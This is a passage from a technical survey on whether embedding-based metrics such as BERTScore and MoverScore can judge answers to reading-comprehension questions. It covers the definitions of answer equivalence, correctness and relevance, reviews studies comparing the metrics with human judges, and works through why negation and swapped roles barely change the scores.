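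The question is "Why did Mara close the bakery?" and the reference is "a flood ruined the ovens".

### Five relations

Similarity is a relation between two texts, and it comes in degrees. Zhang and colleagues define an evaluation metric as a function that takes a reference and a candidate and returns a number. This definition doesn't specify how the two texts are alike. Texts with similar embeddings may be alike in topic, grammar, meaning or some mixture of these. "A fire ruined the ovens" matches the reference in topic and grammar but differs from it in one word.

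Answer equivalence means that one answer can take the place of another. The most careful definition comes from Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. A candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage:

- It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
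- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail.

"Flooding destroyed the ovens" meets both conditions. "A flood in 2011 ruined the ovens" does too, because the definition allows a candidate to improve on the reference. Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD answers using this definition. Raters read the question, the passage and both answers, and decided whether the second answer would be at least as informative to the person asking as the first. Two raters of the same example agreed 92% of the time.

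A candidate is correct if it answers the question according to the passage, regardless of the reference. If the question were "Who is Tom?", "Mara's nephew" and "the person who opened the bookshop" would both be correct, though neither contains the information in the other. A candidate can also be equivalent to the reference without being correct. If an annotator had mistakenly written "a fire ruined the ovens" as the reference, "fire destroyed the ovens" would be equivalent to it but wrong.

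Studies don't always distinguish correctness from equivalence or similarity. The name *MOCHA* refers to modeling correctness, but Chen and colleagues had workers compare each candidate with the reference, which is nearer to equivalence. In *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) found a similar mismatch between datasets. The labels for pairs of SQuAD answers record similarity, while those for NQ-open record whether a model's answer is true. They give the example that the men's and women's champions are both right answers to a question about who won the last FIFA World Cup, even though the two answers are not similar.

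Answer relevance means that the candidate addresses what was asked, whether or not it is right. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023), a set of metrics for systems that look up passages before answering, leaves factual accuracy out of answer relevance but counts incomplete and redundant answers as less relevant. *RESIN* (2026), which reports *Ragas* answer relevance scores, also notes that an incorrect answer can still be relevant. For example, "The rent went up" is a relevant but false answer to the question about Mara's bakery.

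The table compares four candidates. Its second column gives token F1 after the SQuAD cleaning step, as a simple measure of similarity.

| Candidate | Token F1 | Equivalent | Correct | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flooding destroyed the ovens" | 0.33 | yes | yes | yes |
| "a fire ruined the ovens" | 0.67 | no | no | yes |
| "the rent went up" | 0 | no | no | yes |
| "Tom opened a bookshop" | 0 | no | no | no |

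The last candidate is true according to the passage, but it doesn't answer the question.

A passage has context relevance if it contains something that helps to answer the question. Es and colleagues define this more narrowly, as the extent to which a passage contains only what is needed to answer the question, and they score it by the share of its sentences that are needed. The passage about Mara would score 1/3, because the second sentence alone answers the question. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) instead defines the usefulness of a passage as the relative change in answer quality when a model receives it. This usefulness had a small positive correlation with the topical relevance of the passages.

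Sufficiency is the stronger form of context relevance, in which the passage contains everything needed to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if and only if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the passage. For the question of how many years after the flood the bookshop opened, the sentence about the flood and the sentence about the bookshop are each relevant, but they are sufficient only together. Joren and colleagues also don't count a passage as sufficient if the reader has to guess a connection. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to establish where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

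This definition does not mention a reference, and the plausible answer may be false. An article that wrongly dated the flood to 2012 would still be sufficient for the question of when the flood happened. Sufficiency is therefore weaker than entailment of the reference, which requires the passage to support one particular answer. Joren and colleagues compared the two on 115 hand-labeled examples. Of the passages that an entailment model classified as supporting the reference, 94% were sufficient, but they included only 73% of all the sufficient passages.

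A correct answer is always relevant, an answer equivalent to a correct reference is correct, and a sufficient passage contains something that helps answer the question. None of these implications holds in reverse, and high similarity guarantees none of the other four relations.

### The argument from missing inputs

The main argument against treating a BERTScore or MoverScore value as a verdict on an answer has two premises and a conclusion:

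1. With fixed settings, the score depends only on the two texts compared.
2. Whether a candidate is right can depend on the question and the passage as well.
3. So some pairs of texts must get the same score in one case where the candidate is right and in another where it is wrong.

The settings include the language model, the layer and any idf weights.

In a NarrativeQA example from Chen and colleagues, the reference answer is "drug dealers", and "two men" is also correct because of how the passage describes the men. If the passage instead had two male plumbers come to mend a sink and two women who deal drugs pick up the package, "two men" would be wrong. The score would be the same for both passages, because the answer and the reference being compared have not changed. Any cut-off between right and wrong answers would therefore misjudge one of the two cases.

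Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. One SQuAD question is about which types of teachers are retiring the most, with the reference "secondary school teachers" and the candidate "secondary school". Bulian and colleagues point out that these are equivalent only because the question already mentions teachers, and would not be if it were about schools. Equivalence can also depend on the date, since "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only in June 2022.

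The argument applies to exact match, token F1 and any other metric that compares only the reference and the candidate. It would also apply to a person who marked answers without seeing the question or the passage. It proves that such errors are possible, but not that they are common.

### The argument from symmetry

Another argument concerns the direction of the comparison. Swapping the reference and the candidate in BERTScore exchanges precision and recall:

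P(a, b) = R(b, a).

Swapping a and b exchanges BERTScore's precision and recall, but F treats the two alike, so F(a, b) = F(b, a) provided the idf weights stay fixed. The mover distance is also symmetric, because any plan that moves the words of a onto the words of b can be reversed, and the straight-line distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions.

Most of the relations that matter in reading comprehension hold in only one direction. "Tom" answers the question "Who opened the bookshop?", "A flood ruined the ovens" entails "Something ruined the ovens", and a passage can contain enough information to answer a question, but none of these relations holds in reverse.

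Answer equivalence is asymmetric under Bulian and colleagues' definition. One SQuAD question asks what else is typical of the weather in Southern California, apart from sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain", which omits the essential word "infrequent". If the roles were reversed, "infrequent rain" would improve on the reference "rain" and deserve full credit. Token F1 is 0.67 in both directions. BERTScore's F is also the same in both directions, 0.789 with the made-up cosines used earlier (0.95 for the same word and 0.40 for different words), so no cut-off on either metric can accept one answer and reject the other.

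This argument doesn't apply to precision and recall taken separately. Recall falls when the candidate leaves something out and precision falls when it adds something, so they roughly correspond to the two conditions for equivalence. But precision doesn't distinguish a useful addition from a misleading one, because any extra word with the same highest cosine similarity to a reference word lowers it by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues mention that an asymmetric cost matrix could bias a mover distance toward precision or recall, but MoverScore itself doesn't use one.

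In Bulian and colleagues' data, ignoring direction reduced agreement with human raters by a real but limited amount. A classifier trained to predict the raters' judgments agreed with them on 89.7% of the test examples, while a symmetrized version agreed on 84.6%.

### Comparing an answer with the question

Comparing a candidate answer with the question instead of the reference is a poor way to measure relevance, because the question itself would get a perfect score without answering anything. Restatements of the question would score next highest. For example, "Mara did close the bakery" contains five of the six words in "Why did Mara close the bakery?", while the right answer, "a flood ruined the ovens", shares only "the" with it.

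With the same made-up cosines, and leaving out punctuation, the restatement has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of

(5 × 0.95 + 0.40) / 6 = 0.858,

so F is 0.90. The right answer has a precision of 0.51, a recall of 0.49 and an F of 0.50. With real embeddings the gap would be smaller, since "ovens" is related to "bakery", but the order would almost certainly be the same. A good answer supplies what the question lacks, and a similarity score penalizes exactly that.

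### How much the reference makes up for

Overlap metrics are useful for marking answers only because an annotator wrote the reference after reading the question and the passage, so it already reflects much of what the question requires. If the question asks why a bakery closed and the annotator has worked out that a flood was the cause, a metric only has to detect whether the candidate gives the same reason.

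Bulian and colleagues' data suggest that on SQuAD the reference answer makes up for most of the missing context. They inspected 100 random examples and found that only about 2–3% required a closer look at the passage. They also trained their classifier on different inputs and tested it on one system's answers. It agreed with the raters on 89.3% of examples when given only the two answers, 90.7% when also given the question, and 89.5% when given the passage as well. They suggest that the passage didn't help because few training examples needed it and most of its text was irrelevant. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a metric trained on *MOCHA* did nearly as well without the passage.

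On SQuAD, most of BERTScore's errors come from the difference between similarity and equivalence rather than from the missing question or passage. BERTScore agreed with the raters on 74.5% of the same system's answers. The answers-only classifier scored about 15 points higher using the same two texts, and adding the question gained only another 1.4 points. The passage probably matters more for freely written answers, such as those in NarrativeQA.

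A reference answer is less useful when a question has several right answers and the dataset records only one. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller et al., 2021) gives the example of a passage about the Amazon region that contains two estimates of the number of plant species, "tens of thousands" and "40,000". The reference answer is "40,000", so a model that answers "tens of thousands" gets an F1 of 0.

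Risch and colleagues also collected 942 pairs of differing answers that people had given to the same SQuAD questions, and labeled each pair as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent. After Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus removed duplicates, 56.7% of the pairs were labeled dissimilar and only 12.7% equivalent. All of these answers count as right in SQuAD. Risch and colleagues deliberately included many pairs with no words in common, so the figures don't represent SQuAD as a whole, and some of the human answers may be wrong. Still, the figures suggest that a right answer doesn't have to resemble the reference.

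Collecting more references reduces the problem. Bulian and colleagues scored three systems against all available references (three per question on average) instead of one, and the systems' F1 rose by about 7.5 points. One system's F1 rose from 86.6 to 94.2, while human raters judged 96.7% of its answers acceptable.

Similarity can also work as a proxy if a system's wrong answers look different from the references. This is mostly true on SQuAD, where Bulian and colleagues found that the vast majority of completely different answers shared no word with the reference. Accepting every answer with an F1 above 0.2 agreed with the raters on 82.5% of test examples. In ROPES, the same rule would accept "tip A" when the reference is "tip B". Whether the proxy works therefore depends on the questions and on the mistakes current systems make, and both can change.

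### Shared information or shared topic

A high score may not mean that the two texts being compared contain the same information. *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021) examines which word matches make up the scores. In its introductory example, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". "Nadal lost to Federer" shares information with the reference, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" shares only its topic.

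Deutsch and Roth used news summaries from a 2008 evaluation in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed a given piece of information. For each system summary, they calculated what share of the total weight of the word matches came from pairs of words in phrases with the same information. The average was 25% for ROUGE-1 and 15% for BERTScore. Such matches never accounted for more than half of a summary's BERTScore.

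Deutsch and Roth then grouped the matches by type. Matches between topic words, such as nouns and names, accounted for 57.9% of BERTScore, and matches between stopwords for 32.4%. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object, which they took as a sign of shared information, accounted for 0.9%. Results on a second news dataset were similar, at 59.2%, 28.7% and 3.2%. They conclude that BERTScore largely does not measure how much information two summaries share, and is a better estimate of whether the summaries discuss the same topics.

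The 15% figure probably makes BERTScore look somewhat worse than it is. Words with no real counterpart in the other summary still get a match with a high raw cosine. These matches add a large, nearly constant amount to every score, which lowers the share of the informative matches without affecting how the metric ranks summaries. The count of verbs with their subjects and objects also misses information in phrases such as "the Turkish journalist", as Deutsch and Roth acknowledge.

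The evidence on MoverScore is indirect. Its scores correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 (0.79) than with the experts' measure of shared information (0.61), and ROUGE-1 correlated with that measure about as strongly (0.59). Deutsch and Roth found this pattern in most of the metrics they tested, and they take it as a strong hint, but not direct proof, that MoverScore has the same weakness.

These metrics nevertheless often agree well with people's overall ratings of summarization systems. Deutsch and Roth suggest that comparing topics alone may be enough to produce this agreement. When they restricted ROUGE to noun phrases, which express little or no information alone, its system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.79, against 0.80 for the full metric. Good summarization systems evidently tend to pick the right topics too. Comparing topics helps less in reading comprehension, where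 right and wrong candidates often come from the same passage and share a topic, as "tip A" and "tip B" do.

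## How well the scores agree with human judges of answers

*Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen et al., 2019) was the first study of BERTScore on answers to questions. It used 500 model answers to questions from NarrativeQA, 500 from ROPES and 300 from a SemEval-2018 task about everyday events. The SemEval questions were multiple choice, so the researchers had a model write its own answers and used the correct options as references. A pointer-generator network, which writes word by word and can copy words from the passage, produced the answers for NarrativeQA and SemEval. A version of BERT trained to select spans produced those for ROPES. Two of the researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated closely (Pearson's r was at least 0.95 on each dataset).

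They left out answers identical to the reference, which every metric scores correctly, so the correlations cover only the harder cases. These are the Spearman correlations with the human scores:

| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.617 | 0.443 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.570 | – |
| METEOR | 0.752 | 0.642 | – |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.591 |
| Sentence mover's similarity | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.376 |
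| BERTScore | 0.733 | 0.406 | 0.448 |
| BERTScore with passage and question | 0.741 | 0.415 | 0.434 |

On NarrativeQA, BERTScore agreed with human judges almost as well as METEOR and slightly better than ROUGE-L, although by Kendall's τ it was level with ROUGE-L (0.573 against 0.577). On SemEval it fell below even BLEU-1. This is surprising because many SemEval references share no words with the passage or the question, so a metric that recognizes paraphrase should have its greatest advantage there. For example, the reference answer to a question about why someone threw away the old batteries is "They were no longer useful". All the word-matching metrics also did worse on SemEval than on NarrativeQA, but METEOR's correlation dropped by only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for BERTScore.

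About 400 of the 500 ROPES answers got the lowest human score, probably because removing the exact matches from two-option questions leaves mostly the wrong option. The ROPES correlation therefore depends largely on whether a metric ranks the remaining hundred or so answers above wrong options like "tip A". Token F1 did this better than BERTScore, although it also has trouble with such labels.

Sentence mover's similarity is similar to MoverScore but designed for longer texts. It averages the ELMo embeddings of the words in each sentence and applies the transport rule to whole sentences. Most answers are a single sentence or less, so it usually just compares two averages. It had the lowest correlation with human judgments on NarrativeQA and ROPES but did better than BERTScore on SemEval.

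### Giving BERTScore the passage

The last row of the table is for a variant of BERTScore that also takes the passage and question as input. Chen and colleagues joined the passage, the question and the answer into one text, ran BERT on it, and kept only the embeddings of the answer's words. They did the same for the reference and then matched the two answers as usual. This way, the embeddings of "two men" could reflect the statement in the passage that the men are drug dealers.

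Joining the passage and question to each answer before computing BERT embeddings raised the correlation with human judgments by 0.008 on NarrativeQA and 0.009 on SemEval, neither a statistically significant gain, and lowered it by 0.014 on ROPES. Chen and colleagues point out that BERT's original training included no inputs joined in this way, and they suggest that fine-tuning it on question answering might help. Another possible reason is that the same long passage influences the embeddings of both the candidate and reference answers, making them more alike whether or not the candidate is right.

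Deutsch and Roth (2022) tested a similar version in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. Their answers came from programs that check a summary by generating questions from one text and answering them from another. For example, a question generated from a news story might have the expected answer "emergency responders", while the model's answer from the second text is "paramedics". Deutsch and Roth used RoBERTa-large to compute each answer's embeddings within its own text, then compared only the answers. In each of three settings, they labeled 200 pairs by hand for whether the two phrases had the same meaning, and they used the best possible cut-off for each method.

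BERTScore classified 81.0%, 79.5% and 82.5% of the pairs correctly in the three settings, compared with 84.0%, 79.5% and 91.0% for token F1. In the second setting, giving every pair the more common label would have been right 78.5% of the time, so neither metric added much. BERTScore had a lower squared error than F1 in two of the three settings, meaning its scores were closer overall to 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest. Its improvements over F1 came from recognizing paraphrases that shared no words, although it gave "paramedics" only 0.20 after Deutsch and Roth rescaled the scores to run from about 0 to 1.

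### Why MOCHA's results vary so much

*MOCHA* is much larger than the 2019 collection, with 40,000 human scores for answers to questions from six datasets. Chen and colleagues again removed exact matches. For the test set, they averaged three workers' scores for each freely written answer and two for each span. They ran BERTScore with RoBERTa-large at the 17th layer, the setting its developers recommend, so a poor choice of model does not obviously explain the results.

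For the four datasets with freely written answers, the researchers generated answers with a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and with back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. They added answers from the pointer-generator network for NarrativeQA and MCScript, and also used some second human references for NarrativeQA. A BERT model selected spans for Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell which words refer to the same thing. Two models built for numerical reasoning answered the DROP questions, which cover football games, census results and history.

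The table shows Pearson correlations on the test sets, together with the average lengths of references and candidates.

| Dataset | Reference / candidate length | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (everyday events in blogs) | 7.5 / 8.8 | 0.711 | 0.779 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 3.9 / 3.9 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| NarrativeQA | 5.8 / 5.9 | 0.615 | 0.534 |
| DROP | 3.6 / 5.1 | 0.568 | 0.328 |
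| Quoref | 2.3 / 8.2 | 0.716 | 0.286 |
| MCScript (simple stories) | 4.3 / 4.1 | 0.502 | 0.194 |
| Average | | 0.624 | 0.450 |

BERTScore's average is lower than those of BLEU-1 (0.486), ROUGE-L (0.503) and METEOR, but it did better than all three on CosmosQA. Chen and colleagues' other figures suggest a few possible explanations for why BERTScore works this well on one dataset and hardly at all on another.

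The most likely explanation is the source of the correct answers. In CosmosQA and SocialIQA, most answers with a human score of 5 were back-translations, which paraphrase the reference, while the wrong answers came mostly from GPT-2, which rarely answered correctly. A metric could therefore correlate well with the human scores just by telling back-translations apart from GPT-2's output.

Chen and colleagues' results for LERC, the metric they trained on *MOCHA*'s human scores, support this explanation. On CosmosQA's validation set, LERC's correlation was 0.714 among back-translations and 0.636 among GPT-2's answers, but 0.852 on both together. On SocialIQA, the corresponding figures were 0.602, 0.596 and 0.777. The difference between the sources evidently accounts for part of the overall correlation on these two datasets. On MCScript and NarrativeQA, the overall correlation lies between those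 for the separate sources. There is no such breakdown for BERTScore, so the explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, the 0.779 on CosmosQA overstates the agreement with human judges on answers that a system writes itself.

Length probably matters on Quoref, where the average candidate was more than three times as long as the average reference. A right answer with many extra words loses precision under BERTScore. BLEU-1 also penalizes extra words, but its correlation on Quoref still reached 0.578, perhaps because a wrong span often shares no word with the reference and scores zero. BERTScore gives such a span a fairly high score, so the gap between right and wrong answers is smaller and differences in length obscure it more easily. Length can't explain everything, however, because the correlation is 0.584 on SocialIQA and 0.194 on MCScript, though their answers are about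 equally short.

The DROP result is the least certain. The correlation was 0.328 on the test set, which had only 152 answers, and 0.174 on the 97 validation answers. Chen and colleagues also removed every case in which both the reference and the candidate were numbers, because two different numbers always meant a wrong answer. This excluded many pairs of a kind that BERTScore is likely to misjudge.

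Every metric that had no training on human scores did poorly on MCScript. The SemEval questions in the 2019 study also come from MCScript, and BERTScore had its lowest correlation on them too. The two results agree even though the scorers and the versions of BERTScore were different, but both cover the same kind of questions.

### The encoder matters more than the matching

In *MOCHA*, a BERT model trained to rate sentence similarity had an average correlation of 0.676 with human judgments, compared with 0.450 for BERTScore and 0.751 for LERC. Like BERTScore, it took only the reference and the candidate as input. It closed about three quarters of the gap between BERTScore and LERC without using the question, the passage or any human scores of answers.

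Risch and colleagues tested more directly whether the embeddings or the matching caused the problem. They ran BERTScore's matching with two encoders, the models that produce the embeddings. The plain version used ordinary BERT, or a similar model for German. The other used a multilingual model that developers had trained on paraphrases and on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Risch and colleagues also separated pairs of answers that share words from pairs that share none, where F1 is always zero. The figures are Pearson correlations with human labels:

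| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Plain BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, similarity-trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| One embedding per answer, same trained encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
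| Model that reads both answers together | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Plain BERTScore did no better than F1 on SQuAD pairs with shared words. On pairs without shared words, where embeddings ought to be most useful, its correlation with human judgments was 0.27, lower than METEOR's. The trained encoder raised the correlation to 0.52 with the same matching rule. Two human labelers correlated with each other at 0.61 on these pairs, so the trained encoder closed most of the gap between plain BERTScore and human agreement. On the corresponding pairs in the German dataset GermanQuAD, it raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.41.

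The matching rule mattered much less. When Risch and colleagues used the same trained encoder to produce a single embedding for each answer, without matching any words, the correlations were at most 0.04 lower. Their own metric did better than either method. Its model processes both answers together instead of embedding them separately, so words in one answer can affect how the model represents words in the other.

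The comparison between the encoders doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in size and languages. The layers differed too: plain BERTScore used BERT's second layer, while the trained version used its encoder's last. But this didn't put plain BERTScore at a disadvantage, since the first two layers gave it the highest correlations on SQuAD. Short answers can therefore favor a different layer from translations, for which Zhang and colleagues had selected the ninth.

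The SQuAD and GermanQuAD figures come from pairs of human answers, so they show how well a metric recognizes similar meaning rather than how well it detects a model's mistakes. NQ-open is closer to ordinary use because its candidates are model answers. Plain BERTScore's correlation there was only 0.16, less than half of F1's, even for answers that share words with the reference.

### Long answers

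An answer of several sentences resembles the translations and summaries BERTScore was designed for, and its words have plenty of context, so one might expect BERTScore to do better on long answers than on short ones. Researchers often test this by asking people which of two answers is better and counting how often a metric scores that answer higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare answers written by people and by GPT-3. They added comparisons from two earlier studies, including one on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web. The table gives the share of pairs in which each metric agreed with the human choice.

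| Answers compared | BERTScore | ROUGE | Choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-3 answers, judged by experts | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| WebGPT against human | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| WebGPT against WebGPT | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Earlier system against human | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Earlier systems against each other | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Experts agreed with one another on 80% of pairs, so none of these figures is close to human performance. BERTScore did best when comparing answers from the earlier systems with each other, where only a metric trained on human preferences did better, by 0.01. For the same systems, BERTScore picked the more coherent answer 69% of the time, more often than any other metric. But when a person had written one of the answers, it did slightly worse than guessing.

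Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *LFQA-E*, built a larger test with 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. Some answers came from students or Reddit users, and others from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. The researchers deliberately paired answers of similar quality. Judges compared them with a reference that experts had checked, and could declare a tie. BERTScore agreed with the judges on 54.1% of the English comparisons and 52.4% of the Chinese ones. GPT-4o, a large language model prompted to grade the answers, agreed on 61.7% and 53.2%. In Chinese, a rule based only on length reached 52.6%, close to both.

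Pairwise choices aren't an ideal test of a metric. Xu and colleagues found that even experts disagreed because they gave different weights to qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) recommends using overall preferences to rank whole systems, but not to assess single answers or metrics.

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, avoided this problem by having people rate each answer for correctness and informativeness. They collected ratings for 2,079 answers from seven language models, including GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and several versions of Llama. The Spearman correlations below are averages across the seven models.

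| Dataset | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 judge with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE (open questions from Yahoo! Answers) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| WikiEval (factual questions about Wikipedia pages) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

On WikiEval, BERTScore did better than the GPT-4 judge but only as well as ROUGE-L. Xian and colleagues link the difference between datasets to the kind of question. WikiEval's questions ask for facts that any good answer will mention, while ANTIQUE's can be answered in many ways, and most answers won't resemble the reference. WikiEval has only 50 questions, so its figures are less certain.

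In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), people scored models' answers to statistics questions. BERTScore correlated with the human correctness scores for answers by DeepSeek and LLaMA, but overall no traditional metric agreed with the human scores nearly as well as the LLM judges did.

Xian and colleagues also found that BERTScore falls as answers get longer. This may explain why its overall correlation with human ratings on ANTIQUE is −0.24, although none of the seven models' separate correlations is below −0.10. Longer answers on ANTIQUE tended to get higher ratings from people but lower BERTScores, so if the overall figure pools all the answers, differences in answer length between models could produce it.

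### Comparing systems, and the effect of length

Many researchers use BERTScore only to rank systems, where errors on single answers may cancel out. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this use. Native speakers wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and others judged answers from open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and EuroLLM. On text questions, the Spearman correlation between systems' BERTScores and their human correctness scores averaged 0.817. It rose to 0.867 when an answer also had to be true, relevant and coherent to count as good.

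Simpler metrics did even better. Their correlation with correctness was 0.833 for ROUGE-L and 0.867 for chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters. An LLM judge reached 0.950. Libovický and colleagues suggest that word matching works well here because many answers are names. Each comparison included only a handful of systems, so a single swap in the ranking changes the correlation considerably. On questions about pictures, BERTScore's correlation was sometimes negative.

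BERTScore also makes large differences between systems look small. On the Greek school examinations in *Pass or Fail?* (2026), models' average BERTScores all lay between 64% and 71%. Llama-8B got 65.68% from BERTScore and 30.81% from an LLM judge on one set of exams, while Gemma-4-26B got 69.36% and 83.46% on another. This comparison is with an LLM judge rather than with people. However, a mathematics answer that even a non-expert could see was completely wrong received a BERTScore of 0.70, about the same as the better models' averages.

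The most detailed recent study of differences between systems is *RECOM* (June 2026). Krishnappa, Das and colleagues collected questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer them in fewer than 50 words. The references were people's posted replies, with a median of 14 per question. Removing questions that any model refused to answer left 11,528. These ask for opinions or experiences and come without a passage, so the results apply to reading comprehension only indirectly.

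Krishnappa and colleagues first checked whether a metric could distinguish an answer to the question from an answer to a different, randomly chosen question. Raw BERTScore F averaged between 85.3% and 86.6% for the real answers and 84.3% for the random ones. A raw score of 86% is therefore weak evidence of agreement with human replies, since unrelated answers score only about two points lower. Rescaling widened the gap, with real answers averaging between 19.8% and 26.6% and random ones 13.8%.

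They then used Cohen's d to measure how far apart the metric placed the five models. Cohen's d is the average difference between two models' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect. The largest d between two models was 0.63 for BERTScore's precision and 0.53 for F, both higher than for any other metric they tested.

Almost all of this separation came from length. Answers averaged 11.9 words for Qwen2.5-7B and 32.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and ranking the five models by precision put them almost exactly in order from shortest answers to longest. Each word in a short answer can have a close match in some short reply, while a longer answer usually contains words without a good match. To remove this effect, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line to all five models' answers, predicting each answer's score from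 its word count, and compared what was left after subtracting the prediction. The largest d fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F.

BERTScore may not have missed any real differences in quality, since the models may have been about equally good. Three LLM judges also found only small differences between them. If readers prefer short answers, correcting for length may have removed some real differences in quality. The data include no human ratings, so they can't settle either question. But the original gap of 0.63 mostly reflected answer length, which makes it weak evidence that one model answered better.

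### Was MoverScore tested on answers?

*RECOM* also tests MoverScore on answers, though not against human judges. Krishnappa and colleagues used a version with DistilBERT, a compressed BERT model, and subtracted the mover distance from 1. Real answers averaged between −0.021 and −0.008, and random ones averaged −0.067, so the score depended on whether an answer belonged to the question. The largest difference between two models (d = 0.37) was smaller than BERTScore's, but correcting for length reduced it only to 0.34.

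That makes MoverScore look more robust than BERTScore, but the researchers kept the best BERTScore over all the replies, following the usual practice, while they averaged the MoverScores. Keeping the best score favors short answers that closely echo one reply, so some of the difference may come from this choice rather than from the transport rule. It is also unknown whether the remaining separation reflects better answers or just another difference in style.

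None of the studies with human scores for *MOCHA*, SQuAD, NQ-open, *LFQA-E* or *CUS-QA* included MoverScore, and neither did Xu and colleagues or Xian and colleagues, so the evidence on how well it agrees with human judges of answers is indirect. On translations, greedy matching and transport were about equally good with the same embeddings, which suggests that MoverScore would share many of BERTScore's weaknesses. One reason to expect somewhat better agreement is that Zhao and colleagues' best version of MoverScore uses an encoder with extra training on sentence meaning. Risch and colleagues found that a similar change of encoder nearly doubled BERTScore's correlation on answers without shared words.

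## Negation, numbers and swapped roles

A correlation summarizes a metric's performance over a whole collection of answers, so it can hide errors in scoring answers that repeat the reference almost word for word but add a "not", change a number or swap two names. Such an answer is often completely wrong, yet BERTScore and MoverScore may give it a nearly perfect score, partly because of how they calculate scores and partly because of a property of the embeddings.

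### How little one word changes the score

BERTScore's recall is an average over the n words of the reference. Suppose that a candidate matches the reference closely, and each reference word has a best cosine of s. Now change one word of the candidate, so that the best cosine of one reference word falls to s′. The other terms of the average stay the same, so

fall in recall = (s − s′) / n.

In a 12-word reference, if one word's similarity falls from s = 0.98 to s′ = 0.80, recall falls by 0.18/12 = 0.015. If the candidate also has 12 words, precision falls by the same amount, and F drops from 0.98 to 0.965. In a two-word answer the same change would lower F by 0.09, so a decisive word affects the score less in a longer answer.

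A correct paraphrase can lose more than a wrong near-copy because it usually differs from the reference in several places. If it rewords four of the 12 words, and their best cosines each fall by 0.08 to 0.90, it loses 4 × 0.08/12 = 0.027 and scores lower than the wrong near-copy.

Adding "not" lowers the score even less than replacing a word does. Every reference word keeps its match, so recall doesn't change. Precision is now an average over 13 words, including "not", whose best cosine is 0.80, so it falls to 0.966. F falls by only 0.007, to 0.973.

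Swapping two names does not lower the score in this calculation. "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" contain the same three words, and greedy matching ignores their order. Swapping cause and effect in an answer does not lower the score either.

MoverScore's transport rule has the same weakness. If all n words have equal weight and the changed word is still matched to the same word, the total distance rises by 1/n of the increase for that pair. Here the rise is (0.632 − 0.200)/12 = 0.036, less than the 0.082 that the correct paraphrase adds. Swapping roles adds nothing, because each word can still move to the identical word in the other text. Idf weights replace 1/n with the word's share of the total weight, which helps with rare names and numbers but not with a common word such as "not". Many stopword lists also include "not", so MoverScore's settings for summaries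 could remove the negation before matching.

All of this assumes that the edit leaves the embeddings of the other words alone. With contextual embeddings it doesn't, because each word's embedding depends on the whole sentence. The full formula adds up the losses of all n words:

fall in recall = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ′).

If each of the 11 unchanged words lost 0.01 in similarity, recall would fall by a further 0.009. When roles are swapped, only such losses can lower the score.

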